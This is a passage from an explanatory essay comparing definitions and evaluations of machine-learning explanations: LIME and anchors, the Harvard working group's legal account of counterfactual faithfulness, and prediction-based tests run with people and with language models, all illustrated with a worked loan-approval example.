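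By this standard, LIME explanations have a serious defect because readers can't tell which other cases they apply to. Someone who sees a positive weight on "not" in "This movie is not bad" may assume that "not" also counts as positive in "not good", which is false. Even if the model is close to linear around a case, people may misjudge which other cases are close enough. They also have to add up the weights in their heads.

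An anchor avoids both problems by stating when it applies. It is a rule A that holds for the case x and nearly guarantees the model's output:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z ) ≥ τ

Here z is a randomly altered version of the case, f gives the model's decision, and τ is the required level of precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of all altered cases it applies to. The method searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough.

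A simplified search for Ana's anchor shows how this works, again with all eight possible applicants counting equally. An empty rule applies to everyone and has a precision of 0.75, because the lender refuses six of the eight. The search then tries adding one fact about Ana at a time:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.75 | 1 |
| income of at least 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
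| missed payment | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Adding her time in the job to the rule leaves the precision at 0.75, whatever its value. Adding the missed payment raises the precision to 1, so the search stops. A real model has too many possible cases to list, so the method estimates precision from samples and draws more of them when two candidate rules are hard to tell apart. It also keeps several candidates at each step, in case the one that looks best at first doesn't lead to a good rule.

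The same rule also holds for Ben, whom the lender would have refused even with a clean record. An anchor gives a sufficient condition for the decision, so Ben can use it to predict what will happen to other people with missed payments, but not to work out what would have changed his own result.

### What the students could predict

The user study involved 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They worked with two models, one that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars and one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be rearrested. After seeing ten predictions without explanations, the students tried to predict the model's output on ten new cases. They tried again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and anchors for the other. A shorter version of the study used a model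 that answers questions about photographs, with 20 questions before and after the explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues let the students answer "I don't know" and told them to predict only when very confident. In the results, "precision" is the share of a student's predictions that were right, and "coverage" is the share of cases on which the student made a prediction, so both terms describe the students rather than the rules.

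| Task and number of explanations | LIME: precision | LIME: coverage | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 78.5% | 87.4% | 62.3% |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 63.1% | 95.8% | 45.4% |
| First photograph | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

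Without explanations, precision ranged from 54.8 to 83.1 per cent. With anchors, it was above 90 per cent in all but one row of the results. With LIME, it varied widely, and on the first photograph it fell below the 61.5 per cent that students achieved without an explanation. Students were also faster with anchors. After one explanation, they took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction with anchors and 9 to 29 with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

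Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give people a more precise understanding for less effort. The figures support this if a confident mistake is much worse than an admission of ignorance, but students could predict more of the model's behaviour with LIME. Multiplying precision by coverage gives a rough share of all cases that students got right. After one explanation on the income data, this share was about 61 per cent with LIME and 43 per cent with anchors, and LIME's share is higher in every row of the table. On the rearrest data, students got about 53 per cent of all cases right with no explanation and only 24 per cent after one anchor, because they mostly declined to answer. The answers they did give were almost always right, but they had learned where one rule applied and little about the rest of the model.

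The perfect score on the income data also comes from few answers. If the students split evenly between the two methods, about 13 people made roughly 56 predictions in total. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, later required participants to answer every case, to avoid favouring narrow rules, and found a clear gain only for LIME on the same income data.

The 2018 paper also describes cases where anchors work badly. In one example, the income model places a married man with a high-school education just above its decision boundary, with a probability of 0.57. Almost any change to his details would reverse the prediction, so his anchor needs nine conditions and applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such a case, though readers may still apply them too widely. They also note that two anchors with opposite predictions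 can cover the same new case, though they consider this unlikely.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) found a less expected problem when it applied anchors and LIME to simple text classifiers whose rules were known. When a word that mattered occurred often enough in a document, the anchor omitted it, while LIME still recovered it. Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey, however, that anchors are still a common baseline in tests of attribution methods.

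## Doshi-Velez and Kortz: a description that shows which inputs mattered

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote for people who build or use a model and want to know whether to trust it. The following year, a working group at Harvard took the perspective of someone harmed by a decision and of the court or regulator that hears the complaint. Its ten members included legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. The lead authors were Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist, and Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic.

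Doshi-Velez and Kortz wanted society to benefit from AI systems and still be able to hold someone accountable when a system makes a bad decision. In the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the working paper, Doshi-Velez called explanation "one tool toward that end".

Doshi-Velez and colleagues based their account on the explanations that US law already required of people. They found little consistency in when the law required an explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge mistakes, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Someone injured by a badly designed product can win damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose the design. They found much more consistency in what an explanation contains. People who demand one usually want to know whether certain inputs affected the outcome, and how.

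### The definition and its three questions

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a "human-interpretable description of the process" that led from the inputs in one case to the decision in that case. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which a person can explain how to bake a cake, or how a lender's rules work, without having a particular cake or loan in mind.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz add a principle for what the description should contain, since the definition doesn't specify this. An explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output. An input determined the output if changing it would have changed the decision. An input can also influence a decision without settling it.

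They put the same principle another way. An explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

Each question suits a different kind of complaint. A list of the main factors, ideally in order of significance, helps when society has decided what a decision-maker must or must not consider. For example, a parent may want to confirm that a court considered the child's interests in a custody case, and a defendant may want to confirm that a prosecutor ignored race. The second question helps when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. The working group's example from 2017 is race in college admissions. An observer has to see what difference race made to the decision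 and compare that with the difference a proper use would be expected to make. The third question concerns consistency. A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but customers would have reason to complain if it relied on income heavily in one case and lightly in a similar one.

The loan model can answer all three for a new applicant. Carla earns 30,000, has never missed a payment and has been in her job for three years. In the notation of the formula she has a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, so the model scores her at 0.4 and the lender refuses her. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

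| Change to Carla's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | refused |
| income of at least 40,000 | 0.9 | approved |
| a missed payment | 0.2 | refused |
| less than two years in the job | 0.4 | refused |

Carla's income and clean record are the main factors, and income comes first because it moves the score by 0.5, while the clean record moves it by only 0.2. Income was also determinative, since raising it alone would have got her the loan. The clean record affected her score but not the decision. On the third question, if Carla's neighbour has the same record and the same time in the job but earns 50,000, the lender approves the neighbour, and income accounts for the whole difference. Income also explains why the lender refused both Carla and Ben, even though Ben has missed a payment and Carla hasn't. No applicant without a high enough income can score more than 0.4.

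### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Someone at the lender could have filled in that table without reading the formula, by typing in four applications and writing down the results. This is the working group's main reason for distinguishing explanation from transparency, by which they mean disclosure of how a system works inside.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the kinds of explanation the law demands don't depend on knowledge of the system's internals. These explanations concern how certain factors led to an outcome in a specific situation, and anyone who can run the system can find this out by varying the inputs and watching the output. For example, if there is a dispute over whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the decision changes too, race played a part, and in their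 view the law requires no further information. The company may still want to know whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was to blame, but the legal explanation doesn't have to cover that, and the company can keep its trade secrets.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz also claim that AI systems are in some ways easier to explain than people. An investigator can run a program twice on applications that differ in one respect, which is hard to do with a loan officer who remembers the first one. A system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, while people are unreliable about their own reasons. Social pressure is one reason the law excuses juries from explaining their decisions, and programs don't feel it. But someone has to plan for an AI system's explanation in advance. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still supply them when a patient sues, but a system can't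 if it deleted its inputs to save space or protect privacy.

The argument is sound if an explanation need only show how the output depends on the inputs, but it won't satisfy researchers who think a person must also know the steps in between. It also has a practical problem, because someone still has to run the model, even if they don't need to see how it works. Carla can't submit trial applications to the lender's system, so she must rely on the lender or an auditor to do it honestly. The working group concedes a similar point about stored records, noting that checking whether a system really keeps them may require some transparency.

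### A rule that must agree with the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that regulators treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The AI system takes an input x and produces a prediction, ŷ, which its designer wants to match the truth, y. The explanation system takes the same x and produces a human-interpretable rule, e_x, with the subscript indicating that the rule can differ from case to case. The rule is a small model, so anyone can give it an input and get a prediction, ỹ.

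They then require two properties. The explanation must be local, because one person may be refused a loan for their payment history and another for low income. It must also have "counterfactual faithfulness", meaning that it supports correct expectations about what would happen if the facts were different. If a lender tells a man that his income determined his refusal, he can reasonably expect to get the loan if his income goes up. Such expectations extend only to related situations. An explanation of how doctors treated a frail, elderly patient should carry over to a similar patient who is a little less frail, but not to a young person with cancer.

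In formal terms, the rule is faithful if its prediction equals the model's for the case itself and under small changes to it:

e_x(z) = f(z) for x and for every z close to x

Here f stands for the model's decision. LIME's weighted sums can serve as such rules, with the same threshold of 0.6 for approval. The earlier versions, which weight all applicants equally, are convenient because they give every applicant the same rule. The two-fact version, 0.15 + 0.4a + 0.3b, matches the lender's decision for all four combinations of income and payment record, so it passes the test for every applicant.

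The one-fact version, 0.3 + 0.4a, amounts to "approve anyone with the income". It fails where income is high and the applicant has missed a payment. How badly it fails depends on what counts as a small change. Suppose that a small change means altering one of the three facts. Each applicant then has three close variants, which makes four cases to check:

| Applicant | Lender's decision | One-fact rule | Agreement on the applicant and three variants |
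|---|---|---|---|
| income, clean record | approved | approved | 3 of 4 |
| income, missed payment (Ana) | refused | approved | 2 of 4 |
| no income, clean record (Carla) | refused | refused | 4 of 4 |
| no income, missed payment (Ben) | refused | refused | 3 of 4 |

"No income" here means an income below 40,000. For Carla, the one-fact rule is perfectly faithful. It correctly predicts that she is refused, that a higher income would get her the loan, and that neither of the other two changes would affect the decision. The combination it gets wrong is two changes away from her case. For Ana, the rule gets the actual decision wrong.

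The test measures how often an explanation system is faithful, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider one of its main advantages. A regulator can also use it to find the cases in which the system isn't faithful. The one-fact rule matches the lender's decision for 75 per cent of the eight possible applicants. If a faithful rule must also get every one-change variant right, the figure falls to 25 per cent, because only applicants like Carla pass. The two-fact rule reaches 100 per cent either way. The result also depends on which output the regulator compares. The two-fact rule is off by 0.05 on every score, so it would fail for every applicant if the test required identical scores. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much error to tolerate.

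The working group suggests that with a measurable rate, the law could require a system to be explainable some proportion of the time, or in certain kinds of cases, leaving it free to use more complex logic for the few cases that need it. The group also expects that separating the two systems would let companies specialise in explanation.

The one-fact rule's 75 per cent success rate is an average: the rule succeeds for everyone in three groups of applicants and fails for everyone in the fourth. Applicants in the fourth group, who are in Ana's position, would have an explanation that implies they got the loan. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss this, but could find it by examining the failures, which the same test identifies.

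### "Human-interpretable" and "small"

The formal test measures only agreement with the model, so an exact copy of the model would earn a faithfulness rate of 100 per cent, even if it were as unreadable as the full printout of a large network. The condition that the rule be human-interpretable excludes such a copy, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues never define that term, although it is central to their definition of an explanation. Instead, they give examples: age, gender, trees, street signs and hypertension are human-interpretable, while pixel values are not. They also discuss at some length how to translate raw inputs into familiar terms.

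A second gap is that the working paper doesn't offer a way to decide which changes count as "small". Carla's income is 10,000 below the loan model's threshold of 40,000. If a small change to income means up to 5,000 either way, no small change to her application would alter the decision. The rule "refuse" would then match the model on her case and on every case close to it, so it would count as perfectly faithful, but she would learn nothing from it. The same problem arises in setting LIME's neighbourhood. The working paper's examples suggest that people use their knowledge of the subject to judge which cases are related, as with the frail patient and the young one.

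The governing principle rules out both cases. Carla could not tell from "refuse" alone, or from a printout of a million parameters, how much her income mattered. The principle is the most useful part of the account because, unlike the definition and the formal test, it describes what an observer must be able to do with an explanation. A researcher could also test it easily, by giving Carla an explanation and asking her whether a higher income or a longer time in the job would have changed the result. The working group reports no such experiment, so its claim that these explanations are feasible covers only what computers can produce, and the group assumes that readers can use them.

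The provision that an explanation need answer only one of the questions causes more difficulty. Ben scored 0.2. With the income he would have scored 0.5, and with a clean record 0.4, so neither change alone would have got him the loan. The lender could truthfully tell him that income was the main factor, since it would add 0.3 to his score and a clean record would add 0.2. That answers the first question and so satisfies the principle. But if Ben then finds better-paid work and applies again, the lender will refuse him again. The working group's remark about reasonable expectations covers someone who is told that income was the determining factor. Ben was told only that it was the main one, and few applicants would notice the difference. He needed an answer to the second question that covered both facts together, but the group phrases that question in terms of changing "a certain factor".

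Somebody also has to choose which factors to mention. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) group counterfactual explanations with the reasons that US credit law requires, because both highlight some features as the most relevant and withhold the rest. They grant that such explanations let a developer make the model as complex as necessary and keep it secret, while still telling the applicant what would have had to be different. But they argue that these explanations are far more complex and subjective than they appear. Ben's case shows one reason they are subjective. A lender could name his income, his missed payment or both, and each letter would be accurate as far as it went, but each would lead him to do something different. The 2017 definition doesn't specify which letter the lender should send.

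Applicants may also expect slightly more from a counterfactually faithful explanation than it guarantees. The test changes an entry on a form and holds everything else fixed, including the model. By the time Carla has raised her income, the lender may have retrained its model or moved the threshold, and an explanation that was faithful when she was refused would no longer help her.

### The two definitions side by side

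The 2016 and 2017 definitions are often close in practice, and the working group cites the LIME paper as an example of local explanation. But the two definitions differ on several points.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) | Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | deciding whether to trust, choose or improve a model | holding a decision-maker accountable |
| What a person should gain | a qualitative understanding of how inputs relate to the response | the ability to tell how far an input decided or influenced one outcome |
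| Who judges success | the user, within limits that a developer sets | an observer, helped by an agreement test that a computer can run |
| Causal demand | none in the definition | changing a determinative input should change the decision |
| Truth to the model | a separate criterion, local fidelity | part of the meaning of "explanation" |
| Role of the audience | depends on expertise and patience | "human", without further distinction |

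Most of the differences come from what the explanation is for. A practitioner checking whether a classifier relies on message headers can manage with a rough idea of which words mattered. A court deciding whether someone was denied a loan because of race needs to know what the decision would have been if the applicant's race were different. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which is separate from the similarly titled paper by Gilpin and colleagues, describes a wide gap between machine learning, which has repurposed the word "explanation", and fields such as law, philosophy and cognitive science, where the word has a fairly well-defined technical meaning. It cites a 2017 finding that none of the papers on a curated reading list for explainable AI drew on social-science research about explanations. The Harvard group was unusual in including people from both machine learning and law, and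 its three questions come from law.

The two definitions differ less in their causal demand than they appear to in the table. LIME also changes inputs and records what the model does, so its weights come from the same kind of evidence. But a LIME weight is an average that may not fit any actual applicant, as with the 0.3 for a clean record. "A higher income would have got you the loan" is a claim about Carla alone, and running the model once with a higher income could refute it. That makes it more useful to someone who wants to hold the lender to what it said.

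An explanation can also satisfy one definition but not the other. Suppose the lender tells Carla that income and a clean record both raise the score, and that income raises it more. She now has the qualitative understanding that the 2016 definition requires, and she could give a friend sensible advice, but she doesn't know whether the higher income would have been enough for approval. If the lender instead tells her that it would have approved her with an income of 40,000, she has a full answer to the second of the 2017 questions but has learned nothing about missed payments. If she then misses one while looking for better-paid work, the lender will refuse her for a reason she couldn't have foreseen.

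The 2017 definition handles false accounts better. The false letter to Ana about her time in the job describes a process that never took place, so it isn't an explanation in the working group's sense, and no observer could use it to determine what mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues can exclude the letter only with their second criterion.

The 2016 paper is clearly better on the audience, because it says that a practitioner and a layperson may need different explanations, while the working group writes of what is interpretable to "a human". The omission is less serious than it looks, because which of the three questions matters depends on who is asking. A refused applicant will usually care about the second, and a regulator looking for inconsistent treatment will care about the third. *AI Initiative Supporting Prototypes Linking Legal and Technical Interpretability*, the Ethics and Governance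 of Artificial Intelligence Initiative's announcement of a $135,000 grant to Doshi-Velez's laboratory, says that a useful explanation depends on who is asking and why. That still covers only what people want to know, and two applicants who ask the same question can differ in whether they can follow the answer.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society has to decide when an explanation is worth the resources it takes, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues treat explanations as something a user would always want. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore require newly qualified doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, but let experienced doctors work without doing so.

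Doshi-Velez and Kortz identify three conditions under which society expects a decision-maker to give reasons. First, the decision must have affected someone else. An investor may have to explain losing a client's money, but not her own. Second, there must be some value in knowing whether the decision was a mistake, such as compensating the injured person or preventing the same error. A casino, for example, has no use for a gambler's reasons for placing a winning roulette bet. Third, there must be some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur. The inputs may be suspect, as when a surgeon postpones an urgent operation because of the phase of the moon. The outcome may be hard to understand, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. Or people may distrust the decision-maker, as they might distrust company directors who could enrich themselves at the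 shareholders' expense. These conditions are matters of degree, and people need less reason for suspicion to expect an explanation when the injury is serious.

The third condition fits the loan example poorly. Carla's refusal affects her, and she could act on an explanation, but a refusal alone isn't a sign of error. Yet under the US rule on refused loans, lenders must give applicants the principal reasons even if the applicants can't show that anything went wrong. A good argument for this rule is that people often can't suspect an error until they have seen the reasons. If the lender had confused Carla's income with someone else's, the letter naming her income would be her first clue. The working group could reply that no single condition is decisive and that lenders' incentives justify some ongoing distrust. That is reasonable, but it weakens the condition considerably, since most organisations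 that use models to make decisions about people have incentives of some kind.

Statistical evidence and mathematical proof are alternatives to explanation for holding a system to account. Statistics can show that an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal. They can reveal subtle discrimination that no single case would expose, but they can't settle whether a particular decision was wrong. Proof is better still where available, as with encryption, but few real problems are specified precisely enough for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation is best suited to the remaining problems, where nobody can state the objective completely and the inputs may contain errors.

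Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy. A developer who has to explain every decision may reject a more accurate model because nobody can reduce it to a few understandable factors. Likewise, a person who acts on a model's advice may choose an option that is easier to defend over the best one. The working group wouldn't require an explanation of why a toaster stopped toasting, but it would accept a slightly less accurate loan model if people could then verify that it doesn't discriminate.

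Doshi-Velez, Kortz and their colleagues recommended holding AI systems, for now, to a similar standard of explanation as people, so that nobody could escape a duty to explain by handing the decision to a machine. They acknowledged that the standard might change later. They had little data on the resources that explanations would require, and they wanted the role of explanations reviewed periodically as the technology developed.

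## A third view: understanding as the ability to predict the model

The third view provides a test of whether a particular reader understands the model, which the 2016 and 2017 definitions lack. If Carla understands how the lender's model turns facts into decisions, she can predict what it will decide about her neighbour, and anyone can check her prediction by running the model. A researcher can collect many such predictions and measure how often people are right.

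Colin and colleagues argue that people understand a model's rules if they can use those rules to predict what it will do. They support this view with the example of a weighted sum, which people consider interpretable because a user can form a mental picture of it and predict its output for any input.

This view is attractive mainly because a single test rules out both kinds of bad explanation. The false letter about Ana's job would lead her to predict wrongly, and the printout of a large network would not improve anyone's predictions, because no reader could use it. Ribeiro and colleagues needed two separate criteria to exclude both. The test also works for any form of explanation, including weights, rules, pictures and prose, and it doesn't depend on whether people feel they have understood.

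### From a property of models to a kind of experiment

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, summarise this view as the claim that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. They credit the idea to *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a 2016 paper by Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo.

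Lipton used "simulatability" in the same year for a stricter property, which belongs to the model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan model easily meets this definition. A large decision tree is a harder case, because the whole tree may be too big to take in while the path for any one applicant is short. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacities are limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A large network would not be simulatable in his sense even if someone had learned to predict its outputs from examples, because that person could not carry out its calculations.

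Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned prediction into an experiment that works for explanations as well as models. Finale Doshi-Velez also led the Harvard working group, and Been Kim had co-written the 2016 paper. They define interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and concentrate on how to measure it. They distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

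| Kind of evaluation | What happens | Example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | real users do the real task | loan officers use explanations to find applicants whom the model wrongly refused |
| Human-grounded | people do a simplified task | volunteers predict the model's decisions |
| Functionally-grounded | a computer scores a stand-in for quality, without people | a program counts the facts in each explanation |

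Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence, but they are expensive and take experts' time. Functionally-grounded tests are cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. The count of non-zero weights in LIME's formula is a functionally-grounded proxy. Prediction tests are human-grounded, the category between these two.

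Tim Miller, a computer scientist who draws on social-science research about explanation, instead defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This is closer to the Harvard group's principle that an observer should be able to tell how much an input influenced the outcome. Under Miller's definition, correct predictions are at most a sign of interpretability, because a person might make them without knowing the cause.

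### Two tests and a score

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two prediction tests that researchers use. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a case. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output on a changed version of the case. For example, someone might see Ana's application, the lender's refusal and the reason given for it, then predict what the lender would have done if she had a clean record.

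In the counterfactual test that Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described, people say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output, which is the question Ana would ask herself. Hase and Bansal had people predict the model's output on ready-made variants instead, because this is easier to run on a large scale. The original version is arguably harder, since the person must think of the change as well as predict its effect.

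In either test, the score for an explanation is the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it:

gain = P( h₁(z) = f(z) ) − P( h₀(z) = f(z) )

Here f(z) is the model's output on a test case z, h₁(z) is a person's prediction after seeing explanations, and h₀(z) is a prediction made without them. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them, rather than subtracting. In the last round of their husky experiment, Grad-CAM's benefit was 21.2 percentage points as a difference, or 1.34 as a ratio.

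The loan model shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose people who have seen no explanation always predict a refusal, because they notice that the lender refuses most applicants. Others base their predictions on LIME's one-fact or two-fact explanation. The table gives each group's accuracy on all eight possible applicants, and on a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, in which the three types of refused applicant are equally common.

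| What people go by | All eight applicants | Equal approvals and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation: "always refused" | 75% | 50% |
| one-fact version: income | 75% | 83% |
| two-fact version: income and clean record | 100% | 100% |

The one-fact version has a gain of zero on the eight applicants, even though people who had it predicted 75 per cent of decisions correctly. Reporting only the 75 per cent would make the explanation sound useful. On the balanced test, the same explanation has a gain of 33 points. The score therefore depends on the choice of test cases as well as on the explanation and the reader.

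People can also predict a model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves. If a model judges film reviews correctly four times out of five, a person who judges them all correctly and ignores the explanations will predict about 80 per cent of its outputs. Hase and Bansal controlled for this by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that a person who always gave the right answer would score 50 per cent.

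The explanation must not give away the answer either. LIME's two-fact explanation of Ana's case adds up to 0.55, which is below the 0.6 she needs, so people can predict her refusal just by adding the numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original forward test has this weakness because people see the explanation of the case they are predicting. Colin and colleagues imagine an extreme case, in which a method only encodes the model's answer. People would predict perfectly but learn nothing about how the model works. Hase and Bansal avoid the problem in their forward test by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Colin and colleagues remove the explanations before the test.

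### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests, which produced 2,166 usable answers. The models were neural networks that predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, or whether a person earned more than $50,000.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations followed by a round with them.

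The researchers compared LIME and anchors with two other methods. A "prototype" explanation shows a known case that the model treats as similar, and a "decision boundary" explanation shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. A fifth group saw all four kinds together. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, broken down by type of data and then by type of test. Each answer counts once in each breakdown.

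| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one such result even if no explanation helped anyone, so the evidence for these two gains is modest. The evidence that the other methods fail is also weak, because with margins of error of about 8 to 13 points, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of five points.

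One test item shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The original sentence described a film as "bittersweet", and the model judged it positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's output became negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied and gave students no information about the new sentence. LIME gave all three changed words small weights. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 students predicted correctly, about the rate expected by chance.

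Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They rated LIME and the combined explanations highest, although the combination produced no clear gain. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove ratings are useless, but it gives researchers little reason to use them in place of the test.

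Colin and colleagues object that the students always saw the cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice might account for some of the improvement. This is a fair objection to the two positive results, but it hardly affects the many results near zero, which practice would also have inflated.

### Where highlighting helps, and where it doesn't

The husky experiment was the first of three tasks. Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 crowd workers, of whom about 240 per task passed the screening. In the second task, the model distinguished leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the last round, people who had seen no explanations predicted the model's answers correctly 78.6 per cent of the time. With SmoothGrad, the most successful method, the figure was 86.3 per cent. Over the whole task, three of the six explanation methods led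 to significantly better predictions than no explanation.

The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had mislabelled. None of the six methods helped. Accuracy in the last round was 58.8 per cent without explanations and between 54.1 and 62.6 with them.

Fidelity, measured by removing the highlighted pixels, did not predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues suspect that highlighting fails to help when the important regions of the two classes look alike. A patch of colour on a fox's ear shows people which part of the image the model uses, but not whether it uses the ear's width or its pointed tip. They found that highlighting's failure to help correlated strongly with how similar these regions looked. But they had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so their explanation is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

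### Newer studies with people

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared weights with decision-tree rules in a larger experiment on tables of data. It used explanations of the whole model, on the grounds that people apply the same rules generally instead of making new ones for each case. The 340 participants, who completed 27,600 trials, predicted the outputs of a model that judged either wine quality or whether a mushroom was edible. In the counterfactual task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed, participants had to find a change that would reverse the output.

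Weights helped most with the wine data, where the effects were close to additive, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where they were not. This fits the loan model, whose bonus for having both facts suits a rule better than a weighted sum. The difference between the datasets may also explain why some earlier comparisons favoured LIME and others anchors. People did worse on the counterfactual task than on the forward one. They also found rules, but not weights, harder to apply from memory than from the screen.

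Other recent work uses weaker controls. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants sorted 20 texts from each of two data sets without help, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which every method was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A participant who could sort the texts correctly would therefore predict most outputs without knowing anything about the model. By contrast, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made with and without explanations, by both human users and language models.

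### Language models in place of people

Testing people takes time and money, so some researchers use programs instead. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithms trained to do the prediction task and compares their results with human results, including Hase and Bansal's. *ConSim* (2025) uses a large language model, which is given a description of the task and examples of the explained model's outputs with explanations, and then predicts that model's outputs on new examples.

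Poché, who led the work on *ConSim*, also led the September 2026 study that identified its weaknesses. Poché and colleagues repeated the procedure with more data sets and more kinds of explanation, including LIME's weights and written reasons, and used four language models as stand-ins for people. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the model under test was wrong on half of the cases.

They found that a language model could score above 0.7 on several data sets when it was given only the task and the names of the possible answers, with no examples or explanations. Always giving the true answer would earn 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means that the language model reproduced at least 40 per cent of the tested model's mistakes. It could do this without any information about the tested model, presumably because the same texts misled both. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the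 four language models, and the fourth showed no such pattern.

The content of the explanations often made little difference to the scores. In one test with the answers dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods scored 0.712. Poché and colleagues propose that the language models mostly solve the original task themselves and make little use of how the tested model behaves. Explicit instructions to imitate the tested model generally made their scores worse.

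*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that only links each label to its real name. It beat every genuine method, because it let the language model recover the hidden names and solve the task as before. A method can therefore rank first without revealing anything about the model it is supposed to explain. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation as a check, using more cases that the tested model gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the language model can't easily solve alone.

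In their experiments, explanations helped more when the task was difficult, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance, so the results don't show that language models ignore explanations altogether. The stand-ins were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. But a better stand-in might make good use of a list of 5,000 weights that no person would finish reading, and its score would then be weak evidence that people can interpret the explanation.

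A cheap first screening can also save less money than it seems to. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task with crowd workers costs about 50 dollars. Tests with doctors or loan officers would cost far more, so there is more reason to screen methods before those.

### Predicting without knowing why, and the reverse

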